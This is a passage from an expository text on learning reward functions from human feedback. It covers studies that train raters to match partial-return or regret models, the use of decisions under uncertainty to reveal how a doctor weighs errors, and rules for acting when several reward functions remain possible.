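Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do the opposite and try to make people's answers fit the model. Their subjects learned how much reward each object and type of ground was worth in a version of the delivery task, then compared recordings from it. Some received help or instructions meant to make them judge by partial return, others by regret, and a control group received neither.

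The researchers tried this in several ways. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. They also taught people to calculate one of these quantities, using examples, practice and feedback. They then collected comparisons on the same task or on a different one, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth. In the simplest version, they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

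The table shows the share of answers that an errorless version of each model predicts correctly, first for the control group and then for the group that the researchers tried to influence.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 39 to 43 | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same task | 10 | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, different task | 10 | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
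| Changing the question | 9 | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

In every control group, regret predicted the answers better than partial return did, as in the earlier delivery study. Regret also left less room for improvement. Showing people the numbers had large effects on both models, but it isn't a practical remedy, because calculating them requires already having the reward function. Training people in regret made their answers fit the model better on the same task but not on the new one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training tired people, who also reported more trouble concentrating than those trained in partial return.

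The effects of wording were smaller and harder to control. In a version of the task with chance events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge by the change in expected return. The answers didn't fit that model significantly better, but they fit the regret model significantly better, which the researchers hadn't intended.

Answers that fit the model better usually led to better reward functions, but not when people had trained in partial return and answered questions about the same task. In that case, the learner, which also assumed partial return, often failed to find a reward function that produced near-optimal driving. The researchers had generated the recordings from random moves, so few showed the van reaching its destination early. A learner that assumes partial return needs such recordings, as the earlier delivery study found.

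Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked this by adding 50 artificial comparisons in which one segment ended early, and the results improved. The same learner had also found good reward functions from the people trained in regret, although it used the wrong model for them, probably because mistaking advantages for rewards can be harmless, as the earlier result showed. Teaching people to follow a model exactly therefore doesn't help if the model does not determine the important part of the reward. The paper's conclusion states that all the training led to better reward functions, but its summary of results lists this case as a failure.

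It is also unclear whether people who have learned to follow a model still express what they want. The researchers say they change only how people turn their reward function into answers, not the reward function itself. That is easy to accept in this experiment, because the researchers gave the subjects their reward function. But the experiment couldn't show whether learning to follow a model changes the preferences people already have.

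Suppose a rater prefers a delivery that starts badly and ends well to one that starts well and ends badly. If she learns to judge by adding up rewards, she will call the two deliveries equal. The model will then fit her answers better, but only because she no longer reports that preference. An engineer who checks the fit will also no longer see the evidence that the model is missing something.

People sometimes change their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would shape a learning system overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

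Different questions can also provide different information. Judging by partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judging by regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer and telling the learner which is which. This requires people to follow each instruction, but neither instruction has to match how they naturally judge.

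### Decisions that reveal more

A learner can also rely less on assumptions about errors if it observes people in situations that reveal more about their preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) showed that decisions under uncertainty can reveal how a person weighs two kinds of mistake, even if she makes no random errors and doesn't decide optimally.

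In their main example, a doctor in an emergency room decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. (Only the ratio matters, so one number is enough.) If q is the probability that a patient is having a heart attack, the doctor keeps her average cost lowest by treating whenever

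q ≥ c

A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has c = 0.1, so she treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is at least 10 per cent. An observer who knows each patient's probability can find c from the lowest probability at which she treats. If a test showed with certainty who was having a heart attack, every doctor would treat the same patients, and an observer could not find c from any number of decisions.

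The learner needs enough patients near the threshold. To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (d · ε)

decisions, where d measures how common patients with probabilities close to c are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and about 185 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes ten times as many.

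The same principle lets choices between gambles reveal how strong a person's preferences are when that person makes no errors. Here the gambles occur in the doctor's ordinary work, so nobody has to invent them.

The doctor doesn't have to use all the information available. Suppose she looks at blood pressure and heart rate but ignores the electrocardiogram. She treats a patient whose chance of a heart attack is 30 per cent given those two measurements, but 2 per cent given the electrocardiogram as well. An observer who assumes she used everything will infer that c is at most 0.02, and therefore that a missed heart attack is at least 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

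She then sends home a second patient, whose chance is 5 per cent without the electrocardiogram and 60 per cent with it. The observer would now have to infer that c is more than 0.6. No value of c fits both decisions, so the observer can tell that the assumption is wrong. If the observer instead uses the probabilities based on blood pressure and heart rate, the observer correctly infers that c lies between 0.05 and 0.3.

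Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the learner knows what information the doctor uses, it needs no more decisions than the formula above gives, with d measured on the probabilities as she sees them. If it doesn't know, it can still find c, but the number of decisions it needs grows roughly with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. This also requires, roughly, that if a doctor who used different information would decide almost exactly as she does, the two would also decide almost alike at other values of c. Otherwise the learner may not be able to tell a doctor who ignores some of the evidence from one with different priorities.

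The method's assumptions are weaker than optimality but still demanding. The doctor has to make the best possible use of whatever she looks at, and the learner has to know how symptoms relate to heart attacks. She must also minimise her average cost, which the experiments on gambles suggest people don't always do. The theorems cover only separate yes-or-no decisions, not sequences of actions, and they don't allow for random slips. Laidlaw and Russell also show that if we assumed only that the doctor's average cost is close to the lowest possible, even an unlimited number of decisions wouldn't determine c.

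The most revealing situations also depend on the person. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a rational person moves away from a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, so her move reveals nothing about their value. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one she prefers. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people are reliable, but less informative when they make many errors. A demonstration allows so many actions that an unreliable person is likely to pick one that reveals little, while a comparison can limit her to two revealing options.

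### Acting on more than one reward function

When the data and credible assumptions leave several reward functions possible, a learner can keep all of them. The robot must still choose one course of action, so it needs a rule for choosing given the whole set. The thousand mug trips led to three different rewards for the carpet, depending on how the carrier was modeled. In the house with the longer hall, the three rewards imply the following returns.

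| Reward for the carpet | Through the living room | Through the hall |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| −1.4 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| −2 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

If the robot gives all three equal probability and maximises the average return, it crosses the living room carpet. If it maximises the worst-case return, it takes the hall, which never returns less than 7.3. Minimising the largest possible regret also sounds cautious, but it sends the robot across the carpet, because the living room can be worse than the hall by at most 0.3, while the hall can be worse than the living room by 0.8.

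Potential shaping causes another problem for the rule based on the worst return. We can change the reward function in the last row so that both routes return 5 more, without changing any of the person's choices. Its returns are then 12.0 and 12.3, and the worst case for the living room becomes 7.6. The rule now chooses the living room because of a change that we could not detect from any data about her choices. Regret avoids this problem because shaping changes the returns of both routes equally. It still depends on the scale of each reward function, so the engineer has to put the reward functions in a common unit.

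Caution makes the robot perform worse as the set grows. If we assume only that the carrier takes the better door more often, the carpet's penalty can be any number above 0.9. Because the penalty has no upper limit, both cautious rules make the robot take the hall, however long it is. If somebody locks the hall door, the robot leaves the mug in the study rather than cross the carpet. An engineer can avoid this by ruling out very large penalties, but that is another assumption about the person.

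A learner can also give each reward function a probability, as Ghosal and colleagues' learner does. The robot then has a reason to ignore a penalty of 1,000 if that penalty is very unlikely. But these probabilities depend on the model of the person. Ghosal and colleagues show that the learner's belief concentrates on fewer reward functions as the assumed β rises. After one slip, the learner with β = 5 gave the wrong value a probability of 99.6 per cent, so even a cautious robot would have given the right value almost no weight.

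The learner can reduce this overconfidence by treating β as unknown too. If it assigns equal probability to β being 0.2, 1 or 5, the same slip raises the probability of the wrong value to 76 per cent, close to the 74 per cent it would reach with the correct β. This protects only against mistakes that one of these values of β can represent. If the carrier crosses the carpet every day out of habit, the learner will still become certain that she doesn't mind crossing it.

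Siththaranjan and colleagues' learned distributions make it easy to add caution to a chatbot, since a program can score each answer by the low end of its distribution. In their tests, this made harmful answers win less often but slightly reduced accuracy. The distribution captures disagreement in the data, but not an error that all the raters share.

Caution can't fully replace assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and co-authors to a robot that treats every reward function as possible. Whatever the robot does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. If it has to choose between two doors and knows nothing about what is behind them, tossing a coin gives exactly half the largest regret, and no plan can guarantee less.

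An easier option for the robot in the longer house is to ask the carrier to compare the two routes several times. It still needs a model of her answers, but a weak one is enough. If her errors are symmetric, the route she chooses more often is the one she prefers, and the robot doesn't need to know β or the size of the carpet's penalty.
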